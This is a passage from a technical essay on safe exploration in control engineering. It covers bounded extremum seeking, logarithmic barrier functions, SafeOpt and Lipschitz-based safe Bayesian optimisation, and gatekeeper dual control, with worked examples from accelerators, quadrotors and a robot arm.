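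Kim and colleagues point out that the correction would fail at any point in the unsafe region where the slope of the limit is zero, and that nobody can check for such points in practice when the limit is unknown. They also acknowledge that the guarantees for the separate parts of the controller are local and practical, and that no theorem covers the complete controller.

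## A robot arm and a logarithmic barrier: limits on a probe set in advance

The safety filter at Los Alamos corrects the search as it measures the limit, and its theorem doesn't give the size of breach to expect. A designer can also restrict the probe before the search starts by capping how fast the setting moves or adding a barrier that keeps the setting a certain distance from the limit.

### A measurement that changes only the timing

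In the basic loop, a faulty sensor that reads a million instead of one makes the setting move a million times as fast. Scheinker and Krstic (2014), in *Extremum seeking with bounded update rates*, removed this weakness by putting the measurement inside a cosine. To minimise a cost J, the setting θ moves at the rate

dθ/dt = √(αω) cos(ωt + kJ),

where ω is the dither frequency, k is a gain and α sets the strength of the dither. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the setting never moves faster than √(αω), whatever the sensor reads. The method is called *bounded extremum seeking*.

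If J is constant, the setting swings back and forth with an amplitude of √(α/ω), known as the ripple. If the cost rises to the right, moving right raises kJ and makes the phase ωt + kJ advance faster, so the rightward half of the swing ends early. The leftward half lasts longer because moving left lowers kJ, so the setting drifts left, towards lower cost.

To find the speed of this drift, let φ be the phase and J′ the slope of the cost. The phase advances at the rate ω + kJ′ dθ/dt. The time spent near each value of φ is inversely proportional to this rate, and so roughly proportional to 1 − kJ′√(α/ω) cos φ. Weighting the velocity by this time gives

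mean of √(αω) cos φ · (1 − kJ′√(α/ω) cos φ) = −(kα/2) J′.

On average, then, the search descends the slope at a rate of kα/2.

Scheinker and Scheinker (2016), in *Bounded extremum seeking with discontinuous dithers*, simulated a search with ω = 100, k = 4 and α = 1. These values give a top speed of 10 units per second, a ripple of 0.1 and a mean velocity of twice the slope. If the cost is θ² and the search starts at 1, the average setting comes within 0.1 of the optimum after about 0.58 seconds, or nine swings. The simulation used an unstable system with two variables, whose errors would have grown about tenfold every second without control. With each of four waveforms (a smooth wave, a triangle wave and two kinds of square wave), the search stabilised the system and ended up circling the optimum at a distance of about 0.1.

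The ripple usually persists, but according to *On a class of generating vector fields for the extremum seeking problem* (2017), it can vanish if the designer knows the best value of the cost in advance, even without knowing which setting gives it.

### What the speed limit costs

The top speed multiplied by the ripple equals α, and the top speed divided by the ripple equals ω. A designer who sets limits on both has therefore fixed α and ω, and can speed up the search only by raising k.

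Scheinker and Scheinker give an example with a hard limit, an inverter that turns direct current into alternating current. Its switches can connect a source of about 709 volts either way round, but cannot change the voltage. The designer must choose ω first and then set α to 1/ω, which keeps the control signal between −1 and 1. In a simulation with 8,000 dither cycles per second, the output closely followed the desired wave while both the source voltage and the load varied. But with α equal to 1/ω, the descent rate is k/(2ω), so a faster dither slows the search.

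If α stays fixed instead, a faster dither raises the top speed. The theorem guarantees that the search stays close to its average path only if ω is high enough, and it gives no threshold. Raising ω from 100 to 10,000 in the numerical example shrinks the ripple to 0.01 but raises the top speed to 100.

The cap can also slow the retreat from a dangerous setting. On a constant slope, the equation for θ has an exact solution. If the slope is steeper than √(ω/α)/k (2.5 in the example), the phase locks and the setting moves downhill without oscillating, at a speed of ω/k divided by the slope. On a slope of 100, that is only 0.25 units per second. The cost falls by 25 units per second on any slope above the threshold, which may be too slow if a steep rise in cost means damage is near.

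A cap on speed also does not limit the distance travelled. Suppose the sensor's reading falls by 25 units per second for some reason unrelated to the setting. The fall in kJ then cancels the rise in ωt, the cosine stays constant, and the setting can move in one direction at up to 10 units per second for as long as the reading keeps falling. The cap does provide time to react, since the setting needs at least a tenth of a second to reach a danger one unit away.

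Scheinker and Scheinker show that noise averages out here too, as long as it doesn't share the dither's frequency. *Extremum Seeking for Linear Time-Varying Systems with Unknown Control Directions* (Mazenc, Malisoff and Fridman, 2024) allows for any bounded measurement error, even one that moves in step with the dither. It gives numerical limits on the system's distance from its target at every moment, which the 2014 theorem does not. These limits are useful for small errors in a slow loop, but the part due to measurement error grows with the fourth root of the dither frequency. The designer must also know bounds on the system's coefficients and on the measurement error.

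Other results have similar conditions. Karimi, Mojiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariable Newton-Based Extremum Seeking with Bounded Update Rates*, prove that a search starting close enough to the optimum approaches it exponentially, to within a distance of order 1/ω + √(α/ω). The convergence rate depends on the unknown curvature, so they also propose a version that estimates the curvature during the search. That version lets the designer choose the same rate for every setting, but the proof assumes that the settings interact only weakly. *Initialization-Free Lie-Bracket Extremum Seeking in $\mathbb{R}^n$* (2024) extends the guarantee to every starting point for cost functions with bounded slope, but convergence is then slower.

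### A fallback for trained policies

Researchers have used bounded extremum seeking alongside deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) from many trials. A trained policy can act quickly and well under familiar conditions but fail under new ones. An extremum seeker is slower but doesn't depend on past conditions.

In *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025) combined the two in a simulation of the first 12 metres of the Los Alamos accelerator. The policy set 22 magnets to keep the beam narrow and give it the right shape at the end. In the test, they took two of the magnets out of the policy's control and made their strengths oscillate. They also moved one of these two magnets up to 15 centimetres along the beam line.

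The policy alone kept its reward near 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, until about step 160 of 500, then did worse as the disturbances grew beyond anything in its training. The combined controller switched to bounded extremum seeking and kept the reward well above 0.6 until conditions improved enough for the policy to take over again. Over the whole run, it did better than the policy alone, extremum seeking alone, or extremum seeking that started from the policy's settings. Saxena and colleagues note that extremum seeking slows down as the number of settings grows.

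The safety of the combination depends on when it switches. The policy is supposed to hand over to the extremum seeker when the beam's average width, horizontally or vertically, exceeds 70% of the allowed radius. But a beam can touch the pipe at one point while its average width is still below that threshold. The printed formula is weaker than the description, since it leaves the policy in control while either width is below the threshold. To find the widths, the supervisor simulates the beam that the policy's action would produce, so the switching decision requires a model of the machine even though the extremum seeker does not.

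The speed limit did not apply to the policy's training either. At first the policy trained on all 22 magnets at once, and some combinations made the simulator fail. The researchers penalized these attempts heavily, reset the simulator, and trained the policy on groups of magnets before training it on all of them together. They could not have done this on a real accelerator if a failed attempt had made a hole in the beam pipe.

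### The robot arm

*Planning for Change* (Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The researchers trained one policy to push a block across a table and another to pick a block up and carry it. During training, the goal stayed still and the table had a friction coefficient of 1.0 everywhere. In the pushing test, the table had patches with coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5.

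The policy brings the gripper to the block. At first contact, bounded extremum seeking takes over and adjusts the gripper's motion in three directions, based mainly on the distance between the block and the goal. With a fixed goal near the far end of the table, the policy alone pushed the block well until it reached the patch with the most friction, where the gripper lost contact. Extremum seeking alone could not find a useful direction to push in and drove the block off the table. The two together moved the block towards the goal.

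The goal then moved around a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres. The policy alone failed almost at once, while the combination kept the block close to the goal. The combination also followed a goal moving in three dimensions much more closely than the policy alone did. These results come from individual runs in simulation, without success rates over repeated trials.

Saxena and colleagues also prove a time limit for pushing. If the block starts at a distance d from the goal, the averaged search reaches the goal within

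d / (kα/2 − M − v),

where M bounds the effect of friction and v the speed of the goal. With d = 0.3 metres, kα/2 = 0.5 metres per second, and M and v both 0.1, the limit is one second. The block itself then stays as close to the goal as the designer likes, if the dither is fast enough.

The proof assumes that the block keeps responding to the gripper. The policy failed on the high-friction patch by losing contact with the block, and the combined controller cannot recover from lost contact because it never returns control to the policy after first contact. The researchers leave repeated switching to future work.

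The arm pushed the block off the table even though every command that moved it was within the speed limit. Limiting speed makes some accidents milder, such as collisions, but it does not limit all harm, because a block pushed slowly over an edge falls just as it would after a fast push.

### Probing a prediction

An agent can also use a dither without applying it to the world. *Extremum-Seeking Action Selection for Accelerating Policy Optimization* (Chang and Gao, 2024) does this while a policy is still in training. Most reinforcement-learning methods explore by adding random variation to each action. Random differences in thrust quickly unbalance a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, and the agent learns little from the crash.

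Chang and Gao add a sinusoidal dither to each randomly chosen action. They look up the altered action's *Q-value*, the total future reward that a neural network predicts for it, without carrying the action out. They then demodulate the predictions to get a correction, which they add to the original action before the agent carries it out. They don't calculate the slope directly from the network because its predictions change so unevenly between actions that the exact slope is often misleading.

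Adding this step to two standard training methods sped up learning on simulated walking, hopping, balancing and quadrotor tasks, but increased running time by up to 50%. After the same amount of training, a quadrotor policy trained with the correction could follow a figure of eight, while one trained without it lost control. On the balancing task, a dither amplitude of 0.2 worked best. An amplitude of 0.1 slowed learning, and larger ones sped up early progress but made results much more variable.

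The dither is harmless here because it only queries a network. But the safety of the corrected action depends on the network's predictions, which are least reliable early in training and for unfamiliar actions. The method also does not limit the correction or the random variation, so it makes bad actions rarer but does not rule them out.

### From a hump to a wall

A penalty in the cost, like the one for lost beam, can also keep a search away from an obstacle. Scheinker (2016), in *Bounded extremum seeking for angular velocity actuated control of nonholonomic unicycle*, simulated two vehicles that move at constant speed and can only steer. Each had to reach a point on the far side of the other. Without a penalty, their paths passed through each other. When Scheinker added a term to each vehicle's cost that rises as the vehicles approach each other, they avoided the collision. But the term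 never exceeds 2, so a large enough gain from going straight ahead could outweigh it.

Wang, McNamee and Nili Ahmadabadi (2026), in *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control*, use a penalty that rises without limit. The controller minimises

J − μ log h,

where h is the measured safety function, positive inside the limits, and μ is a positive weight. As h approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the total cost to plus infinity. The slope of the new term is −μ∇h/h, so it acts like the weighted penalty in the accelerator study, but with a weight of μ/h that grows as the limit gets closer.

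The task is easier when the designer knows the limit and it applies directly to the setting. *Extremum Seeking Control for Discrete-Time with Quantized and Saturated Actuators* (2019) describes a controller that adjusts the dither's amplitude until it no longer breaks the input limits, while keeping the dither active. The barrier is meant for a limit that the controller can detect only through measurements of h.

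### How the proof limits the amplitude

The theorem gives a stronger guarantee than the practical safety of the accelerator's filter. If the amplitude is small enough and the dither is fast enough, a search that starts safely inside the limit never crosses it. The proof has three steps.

It begins with an ideal controller that knows the slopes exactly. Near the limit, let m be the smallest slope of h on the limit itself, M_h the largest slope of h nearby and M_J the largest slope of the cost nearby. The cost can pull the setting towards the limit, but the barrier's push grows like 1/h. Once h has fallen to

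c = μm² / (8 M_J M_h),

the push is strong enough to guarantee that h rises.

The proof then replaces the exact slopes with averaged ones from a small dither. When h is between c/4 and c, the averaged search still moves away from the limit. If it starts at h = c/2, it returns to h = c within a time calculated in the proof.

Finally, the proof has to allow for the dither itself. Let η be the shortest distance between the places where h = c/2 and those where h = c/4. The dither may take up at most half this gap, so for a single setting the amplitude must satisfy

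a < η/2.

The other half allows for the difference between the real search and its average, which the designer reduces by speeding up the dither. Together the two can at most use up the gap, so h never falls below c/4.

For example, suppose a setting θ must stay below 1, so h = 1 − θ, and the cost is θ². The slope of h has size 1 everywhere, and the slope of the cost near the limit is at most 2. With μ = 0.16, c is 0.16/16 = 0.01. The search is then certain to keep h above 0.0025, so θ stays below 0.9975. The two levels, 0.995 and 0.9975, are 0.0025 apart, so the amplitude must be less than half that, or 0.00125.

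This is tiny compared with the distance of 1 between the optimum and the limit. By the noise formula for a one-variable search, a dither 80 times smaller than 0.1 needs 6,400 times as many readings for the same precision. The advantage of this weight is that the barrier moves the resting point only slightly, from 0 to about −0.07.

The permitted amplitude is proportional to μ, so the designer can allow a larger dither by strengthening the barrier. An amplitude of 0.1 requires a μ of 12.8, but this barrier pushes the resting point to −2.08, where the cost is 4.3. An ordinary search with the same dither would settle near 0, far from the limit, with an average cost of 0.005. The formula is sufficient for safety but far from necessary, and following it here would greatly increase the cost for little gain in safety.

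### Three simulations and the assumptions they break

In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, a setting θ started at −3 and had to stay below −1, but the function being minimized, θ², is lowest at 0. An ordinary search went past the limit. A search with the accelerator's safety filter settled at the limit, but its dither repeatedly crossed it. The search with the logarithmic barrier never crossed the limit.

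The barrier search used a dither of 0.25 and a μ of 3. The proof's formula permits an amplitude of at most about 0.02 for this μ, so the simulated dither was about twelve times too large for the guarantee to apply. The search stayed safe because the strong barrier kept it far from the limit. The averaged search rests at about −1.8, where the function being minimized is 3.3, compared with 1 at the limit. The safety filter ran without a margin. A margin of 0.25 would have moved its resting point to −1.25, where the dither just reaches the limit and the function is about 1.6.

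Wang and colleagues note that a smaller μ brings the search closer to the limit. But the dither has to shrink too, because averaging blurs the barrier as it blurs a peak. Where the dither just touches the limit, the barrier's averaged push is 2μ/a instead of infinite. The cost function in this example pulls with a strength of 2.5 there, so with a dither of 0.25, any μ below about 0.31 would let the averaged search carry the dither across the limit. The designer therefore has to choose μ first, then the amplitude, then the frequency, as the theorem specifies.

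In another simulation, the search had to pass through a corridor slightly less than one unit wide between two round obstacles, which left little room for a dither of 0.25 in each direction. The filtered search crossed the limit and then reached the source. The barrier search got through without touching either obstacle but stopped short of the source, about 1.3 units away according to the formula with the μ of 6 used there.

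None of the three simulations satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a quadratic cost with its lowest point inside the limits, but in the one-variable example the lowest point is outside. It also requires a smooth h, but in the corridor h is the distance to the nearer obstacle, which has a kink halfway between the two. In the remaining simulation, the safe region as printed is an endless checkerboard of rectangles that meet only at their corners, where the slope of h is zero, which violates another of the assumptions. The simulations are therefore evidence that the barrier can work in some cases the proof doesn't cover, but they don't test the guarantee.

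Even when the assumptions hold, calculating a safe amplitude requires the slope bounds m, M_h and M_J, which the designer doesn't know. The margin for the safety filter has the same problem. Measuring the slopes near the limit would involve the same probes that the amplitude bound is supposed to make safe. The proof also gives no formula for how high the dither frequency must be.

The barrier also fails abruptly. If a gust of wind or a delayed reading pushes the setting past the limit, h becomes negative and its logarithm is undefined, so the controller has no signal for bringing the setting back. The safety filter, by contrast, recovered from this kind of breach in the hardware run at Los Alamos.

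## A quadrotor tuned only with settings judged safe

The searches described so far keep little record of the settings they have tried. An agent can instead store all its measurements, fit a model to them, and try a new setting only if the model predicts with high confidence that it is safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a real quadrotor's controller this way in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

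Their method is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which looks for the best setting by fitting a statistical model to past trials and using it to choose the next one. It suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or money. The ordinary version often tries settings far from any it has tried before, because these are the most informative, and this can crash an aircraft early on. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the safe version, an algorithm named SafeOpt.

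### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt starts with a list of candidate settings, a threshold h, and at least one setting the user knows to be safe. A setting x is safe if its performance f(x) is at least h, so in this basic version the same measurement is both the objective and the safety signal.

The model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of settings jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A formula called the *kernel* fixes how strongly the values at two settings are correlated, and the correlation usually weakens with distance. Given the trials so far, the process yields a mean prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The deviation is small near settings the agent has tried and large elsewhere. SafeOpt uses them to compute a lower and an upper bound on performance:

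ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x),

where a larger β means more caution. Each round then has four steps:

1. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h. Here L is a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how steeply performance can change anywhere.
2. Within the safe set, find the settings that may be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the set.
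3. Find the settings that may enlarge the set, meaning those that would certify a new setting if their performance turned out to equal their upper bound.
4. Of all the settings found in steps 2 and 3, try the one with the widest gap between its bounds, and update the model.

The agent therefore has no separate rule for when to improve and when to expand. It does whichever involves the most uncertainty.

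### How far one measurement reaches

The two-humped curve from the one-variable search shows how the first step works. It has peaks of 1.12 at 3.08 and 1.50 at 5.00, with a valley of 0.85 between them. It is never steeper than 1.3, so let L be 1.3. Suppose that performance must stay above 0.8, and that the agent's lower bound at any setting it has tried is 0.02 below the true value.

A trial at 3.08 gives a lower bound of 1.10. Performance can't fall to 0.8 within a distance of (1.10 − 0.8)/1.3 = 0.23, so the agent may now try anything between 2.85 and 3.31. A trial at 3.31, where the curve is lower, extends the safe set by only another 0.18. In the valley, each trial extends it by about 0.025. Beyond the valley the steps lengthen again, and after about 20 trials the safe set includes the higher peak. An ordinary extremum seeker with a small dither would have stayed at the lower peak.

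If the lower bound were 0.06 below the true value, it would drop under 0.8 in the valley and the agent could not cross. Repeating each trial and averaging the results would fix this. But if the threshold were 0.9, more precise measurements would not help, because the true value in the valley would be below the threshold.

Choosing L too low is dangerous. With L at 0.5, the first trial would appear to show that every setting within 0.6 of the one tested is safe, including 2.48, where performance is only 0.60.

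Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant because it was one more number to tune. In their version, a setting is safe if its own lower bound is above the threshold, so the kernel determines the size of the step. Suppose the model's mean before any trial equals the threshold, and one very precise measurement lies two prior standard deviations above it. At a setting whose value has correlation ρ with the measured one, the mean is 2ρ above the threshold and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²), both in units of the prior standard deviation. With β at 2, the setting counts as safe if ρ is at least 0.71. Under the quadrotor's kernel, this holds up to a distance of 0.62 length-scales. The length-scale is the distance over which the user expects performance to change substantially, and doubling it doubles the step even if the data stay the same.

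### The guarantee and the settings it gives up

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the agent eventually finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best *reachable* one. The user chooses δ, the permitted chance of failure. A setting is reachable if a chain of certified steps connects it to the known safe start. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. Sui and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm could guarantee this, because under these assumptions it could not learn enough to certify such a setting.

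The theorem requires a correct L, limits on the noise, and a bound B on the function's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm*. This norm measures the function's complexity relative to the kernel, and it is large for functions with sharp wiggles. The user has to supply a value for B because it enters the formula for β.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test it recommended films while trying to avoid any that the user would rate below average. In the other it chose electrical stimulation patterns for rats with spinal injuries, where bad patterns are often painful. It very rarely made unsafe choices in either test, while a standard Bayesian algorithm without the safety rule made them much sooner. In these applications, a bad probe could give a viewer a film they dislike or cause a patient pain.

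### Thirty flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two gains of its position controller for one horizontal axis, while separate controllers stabilised the other directions. In each trial, the quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre, and overhead cameras tracked it. The performance measure penalised position errors, unwanted motion and large control inputs.

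They chose 10,000 candidate pairs of gains, each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The search started at (−0.4, −0.4), where the quadrotor flew poorly but stably. They set β to 2 and the length-scale to 0.05 for both gains. By the calculation above, one good measurement would certify gains up to about 0.03 away, or four steps on their grid.

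The threshold has to be somewhat lower than the starting performance, or no neighbouring setting could qualify as safe. (The printed formula puts the starting controller itself slightly below the threshold, which is probably a sign error.)

None of the 30 trials fell below the threshold. The first few used gains very close to the starting ones, later trials spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains, which gave a fast and smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with gains of (0.1, 0.1), which make the quadrotor unstable.

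The result shows that the method can work on a real aircraft with few trials. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Berkenkamp and colleagues chose β and the kernel's parameters by judgement instead of deriving them from a known bound. The threshold is also only an indirect measure of safety. They expect an unstable controller to score badly if the trial is long enough, but one that becomes unstable slowly could pass a five-second test.

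### Two particle accelerators

*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. On one, a proton accelerator with a 1.3-megawatt beam, the algorithm adjusted magnets to reduce beam losses while keeping 224 signals below their limits. Exceeding any of these limits can trigger an *interlock*, which shuts off the beam.

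A search over 16 magnets at once would need too much computation, so the algorithm searches along one line at a time. Kirschner and colleagues also limited each step to 10% of the permitted range, because large jumps disturb the machine's stabilising systems. Without the limit, the optimisation took about one and a half times as long.

In a test at low beam intensity with five magnets, two methods without safety rules triggered interlocks, at steps 12 and 19. The safe versions reduced losses without triggering any. At full intensity with all 16 magnets, one safe version finished both runs successfully. Another safe version, which adjusted one magnet at a time, triggered an interlock and stopped after 110 steps.

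Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the model was wrong or that noise pushed a signal over its limit. This experiment had no safety margin, whereas the low-intensity test had used one of 10%. It also merged all 224 limits into one by taking the worst of them, which gives a function with kinks that a smooth model fits badly. After such a failure, they recommend larger margins and shorter length-scales. They also suggest that operators look at plots of the predicted safe set and correct the model if it seems too optimistic, so the safety case depends partly on the operators' judgement.

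On the other machine, an X-ray laser driven by electrons, they observed no beam losses during the optimisation. But they warn that no method can guarantee safety if a machine behaves in a way the algorithm does not account for.

### A bound that users cannot check

The main objection to SafeOpt concerns the bound B on the RKHS norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known ways of expressing this norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. An engineer may know that a motor responds smoothly, but not that its performance function has a norm below 10. Measurements can't provide an upper bound either, because a finite number of them can only show that the norm is at least a certain size.

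To the best of their knowledge, every implementation had therefore replaced the theoretical β with a guess, usually 2, 3 or 4. Another reason for guessing is that the original formula is so cautious. For a failure probability of 1%, and with the kernel-dependent term set to 1, it puts the bounds about 170 standard deviations from the mean on the first trial. A newer formula gives much tighter bounds, but its β is B plus a term for noise, so a function with a norm of 10 still needs a β above 10.

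Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function with several choices of β. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one unsafe trial, on average and for the worst function. It also gives the percentage of runs in which the algorithm never began to explore.

| Choice of β | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Never started |
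|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| From a norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| From a norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| From a norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

The guarantee held when the bound was correct, but the user of a real machine doesn't know which row applies. In the second row, where the bound was too low, one function failed more than thirteen times as often as the 1% failure probability allows. Overestimating the bound to be cautious left the algorithm at its starting point in most runs.

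The average failure rate with β set to 2 is low enough to explain why the quadrotor and many later experiments went well. Fiedler and colleagues accept such guesses where a few failures are tolerable, but object to them where any failure is unacceptable, because the user then cannot safely tune β by trial and error.

### Replacing the assumption

Their remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. If a trial at x gives a measurement y, and the noise never exceeds E, then x′ is safe when

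y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

The process now only chooses among certified settings, so a bad model wastes trials but cannot make them unsafe. The guarantee is also no longer probabilistic. If L and E are correct, no trial is unsafe. In the same experiment, none of LoSBO's runs were unsafe, only 0.018% failed to start, and its final performance was better than that of any version of SafeOpt. However, LoSBO has not been proven to explore everything it safely could.

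The comparison favours LoSBO in one respect, because the experimenters calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which no user could do with an unknown machine. They acknowledge that estimating L from trials would be circular, as it was for the slope bounds of the logarithmic barrier. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. That may be true mathematically, but an engineer can at least say what a maximum slope means and argue about whether a figure is plausible.

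In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to handle several limits and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car. Each trial was one lap of a track, and the car never left the track or broke another limit.

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the search. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and uses a value near the largest of their norms as its estimate. In a test on 200 functions, it underestimated the norm twice. It also tuned a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. With their settings, the theorem guarantees that an entire run is safe with a probability of only about 89%. It also assumes that the norms of the real function and the random ones come from the same distribution. They concede that nobody can sample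 from the distribution that real functions come from, so this assumption can't be checked either.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives confidence bounds for more general kinds of noise. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from how quickly the model's error shrinks as data accumulate. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for a new kind of uncertainty bound, but still needs a starting point known to be safe.

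Practice has changed less. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, finds that most applications still fix β at a constant. It describes the resulting behaviour as usefully "cautious", even though the guarantee often doesn't hold. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which presents a method for robots in uncertain surroundings, also treats a fixed β as sufficient, citing earlier work.

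### Certified jumps and small dithers

Unlike a dither, SafeOpt uses a model to judge whether each move is safe before making it, and its moves are fewer and larger. Both methods need a safe starting point and a measurement that reveals danger. SafeOpt also needs the noise level and either a norm bound or a slope limit before its first trial. An extremum seeker can run without these, but guaranteeing that it stays within a safety limit also requires a slope limit. On the two-humped curve, the calculation that certifies a jump of 0.23 from the lower peak also certifies a dither of amplitude 0.23 around it.

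The two methods differ more when the slope limit, L, is wrong. With L set to 0.5 instead of 1.3, SafeOpt could jump from 3.08 to 2.48 and run a whole trial there at a performance of 0.60. A dither of 0.1 around 3.08 would never take performance below 1.09, whatever the designer believed about L. The small dither limits the damage from one error, though a search can still drift across the safety limit over many cycles. Kirschner and colleagues' step limit gives safe Bayesian optimisation some of the same protection.

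SafeOpt remembers earlier results, so it can find a good setting in tens of trials and compare distant peaks, but it relies on the machine staying the same. In the version by Sui and colleagues, the safe set can only grow. If a propeller were damaged after the tenth flight, gains certified on the first would remain certified, and the agent might try them again. Extremum seeking uses a constant dither, so it keeps measuring the machine's current behavior.

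## A vehicle with an exploration budget and a way back

SafeOpt and the extremum seekers evaluate each setting by how the machine performs there. This is not enough for a moving vehicle, because a manoeuvre can be safe throughout but end where the vehicle can no longer avoid a crash. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed a method called *gatekeeper* to address this. Its newest version allows an experimental manoeuvre only if the vehicle has a safe route from where the manoeuvre ends and the extra cost stays within a fixed budget.

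### Actions that steer and inform

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the theory of *dual control* in 1960. A controller that does not fully know its system has reason to act both to move the system where it should go and to learn how it responds. A driver in an unfamiliar car, for example, may brake once on an empty road to learn how the brakes respond. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that adaptive control considers only past observations, while dual control also considers future ones. The greedy seller in the price experiments ignored the value of learning and acted as if the current estimate were correct, a policy engineers call *certainty equivalence*.

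Feldbaum showed that the best balance exists in principle. Let x be the state of the system and b the controller's belief, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. The lowest expected cost V from here on satisfies

V(x, b) = min over u of [cost(x, u) + expected V(x′, b′)].

The action u affects both the next state x′ and the next belief b′. A probe is therefore worthwhile if the better belief lowers the expected future cost by more than the probe's immediate cost.

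V is hard to compute because it needs a value for every combination of state and belief. A quadrotor's position and velocity take six numbers. Even if a mean and a variance are enough to describe the belief about one drag coefficient, the total is eight. A table with 100 values for each would have 10^16 entries. A second coefficient adds three more numbers and brings the table to 10^22 entries. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) cites the view that the optimal controller is "impossible" to calculate for real processes.

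Exact solutions exist for some simple systems. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives one for a class of linear systems with a single input and worst-case disturbances. Its controller switches to certainty equivalence once it has enough data. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) solves another special case. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) shows, for a one-variable model, that certainty equivalence is optimal at a given step if the expected future cost does not depend on the current input.

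For other systems, designers usually add a weighted information bonus to the mission's objective function. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, object that too large a weight worsens mission performance and too small a weight suppresses learning. Many of these methods also do not guarantee safety.

### How a manoeuvre gets approved

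The original gatekeeper method did not include exploration. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) presents a general version, in which a vehicle follows its planned path only as far as it can still switch to a backup path. The backup path leads to a region where a known controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. The method relies on one known backup path because computing every state from which some safe future exists is generally intractable.

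Naveed and colleagues added learning. They assume that the vehicle's equations are known except for a few parameters, which lie in a known set. In their first example, the unknown parameter is a quadrotor's drag coefficient C, and drag slows the quadrotor by Cv² at speed v.

Before each decision, the planner computes a backup route to the goal with a *tube* around it. A feedback controller can keep the vehicle inside the tube for every parameter value in the set and every disturbance up to a known bound. If the whole tube is clear of obstacles, the backup is safe. The planner then takes five steps:

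1. It proposes manoeuvres lasting 2, 4, 6 seconds and so on, which should reveal a lot about the parameters without costing the mission much.
2. It builds a tube around each manoeuvre and rejects the manoeuvre if any parameter value still possible could lead to a collision or demand too much thrust.
3. It requires the manoeuvre to end on the backup route.
4. It adds the cost so far, the cost of the backup from here to the goal and the manoeuvre's extra cost, and rejects the manoeuvre if the total exceeds the budget.
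5. It carries out the remaining manoeuvre with the best score, or follows the backup for 2 seconds if none remains.

The first step still uses a weighted bonus for information, but a badly chosen weight now leads only to poor proposals, which the later checks can reject. For drag, the measure of information grows with the fourth power of speed, so flying twice as fast yields 16 times as much information per second.

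Suppose the budget is 110, the vehicle has used 30 and the backup would use another 70. A manoeuvre that adds 8 stays within the budget, but one that adds 12 exceeds it. A manoeuvre's score is the predicted narrowing of the parameter set, discounted for time because early knowledge helps all later planning. With a discount of 10% per second, a 2-second manoeuvre that narrows an interval by 0.5 scores 0.41, while a 6-second one that narrows it by 0.7 scores 0.38.

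After the manoeuvre, the planner discards every parameter value that could not have produced the measurements. If disturbances never exceed 0.2 metres per second squared, one measurement at 1 metre per second confines C to an interval 0.4 wide, and one at 4 metres per second confines it to an interval 0.025 wide.

### Why the whole run stays safe

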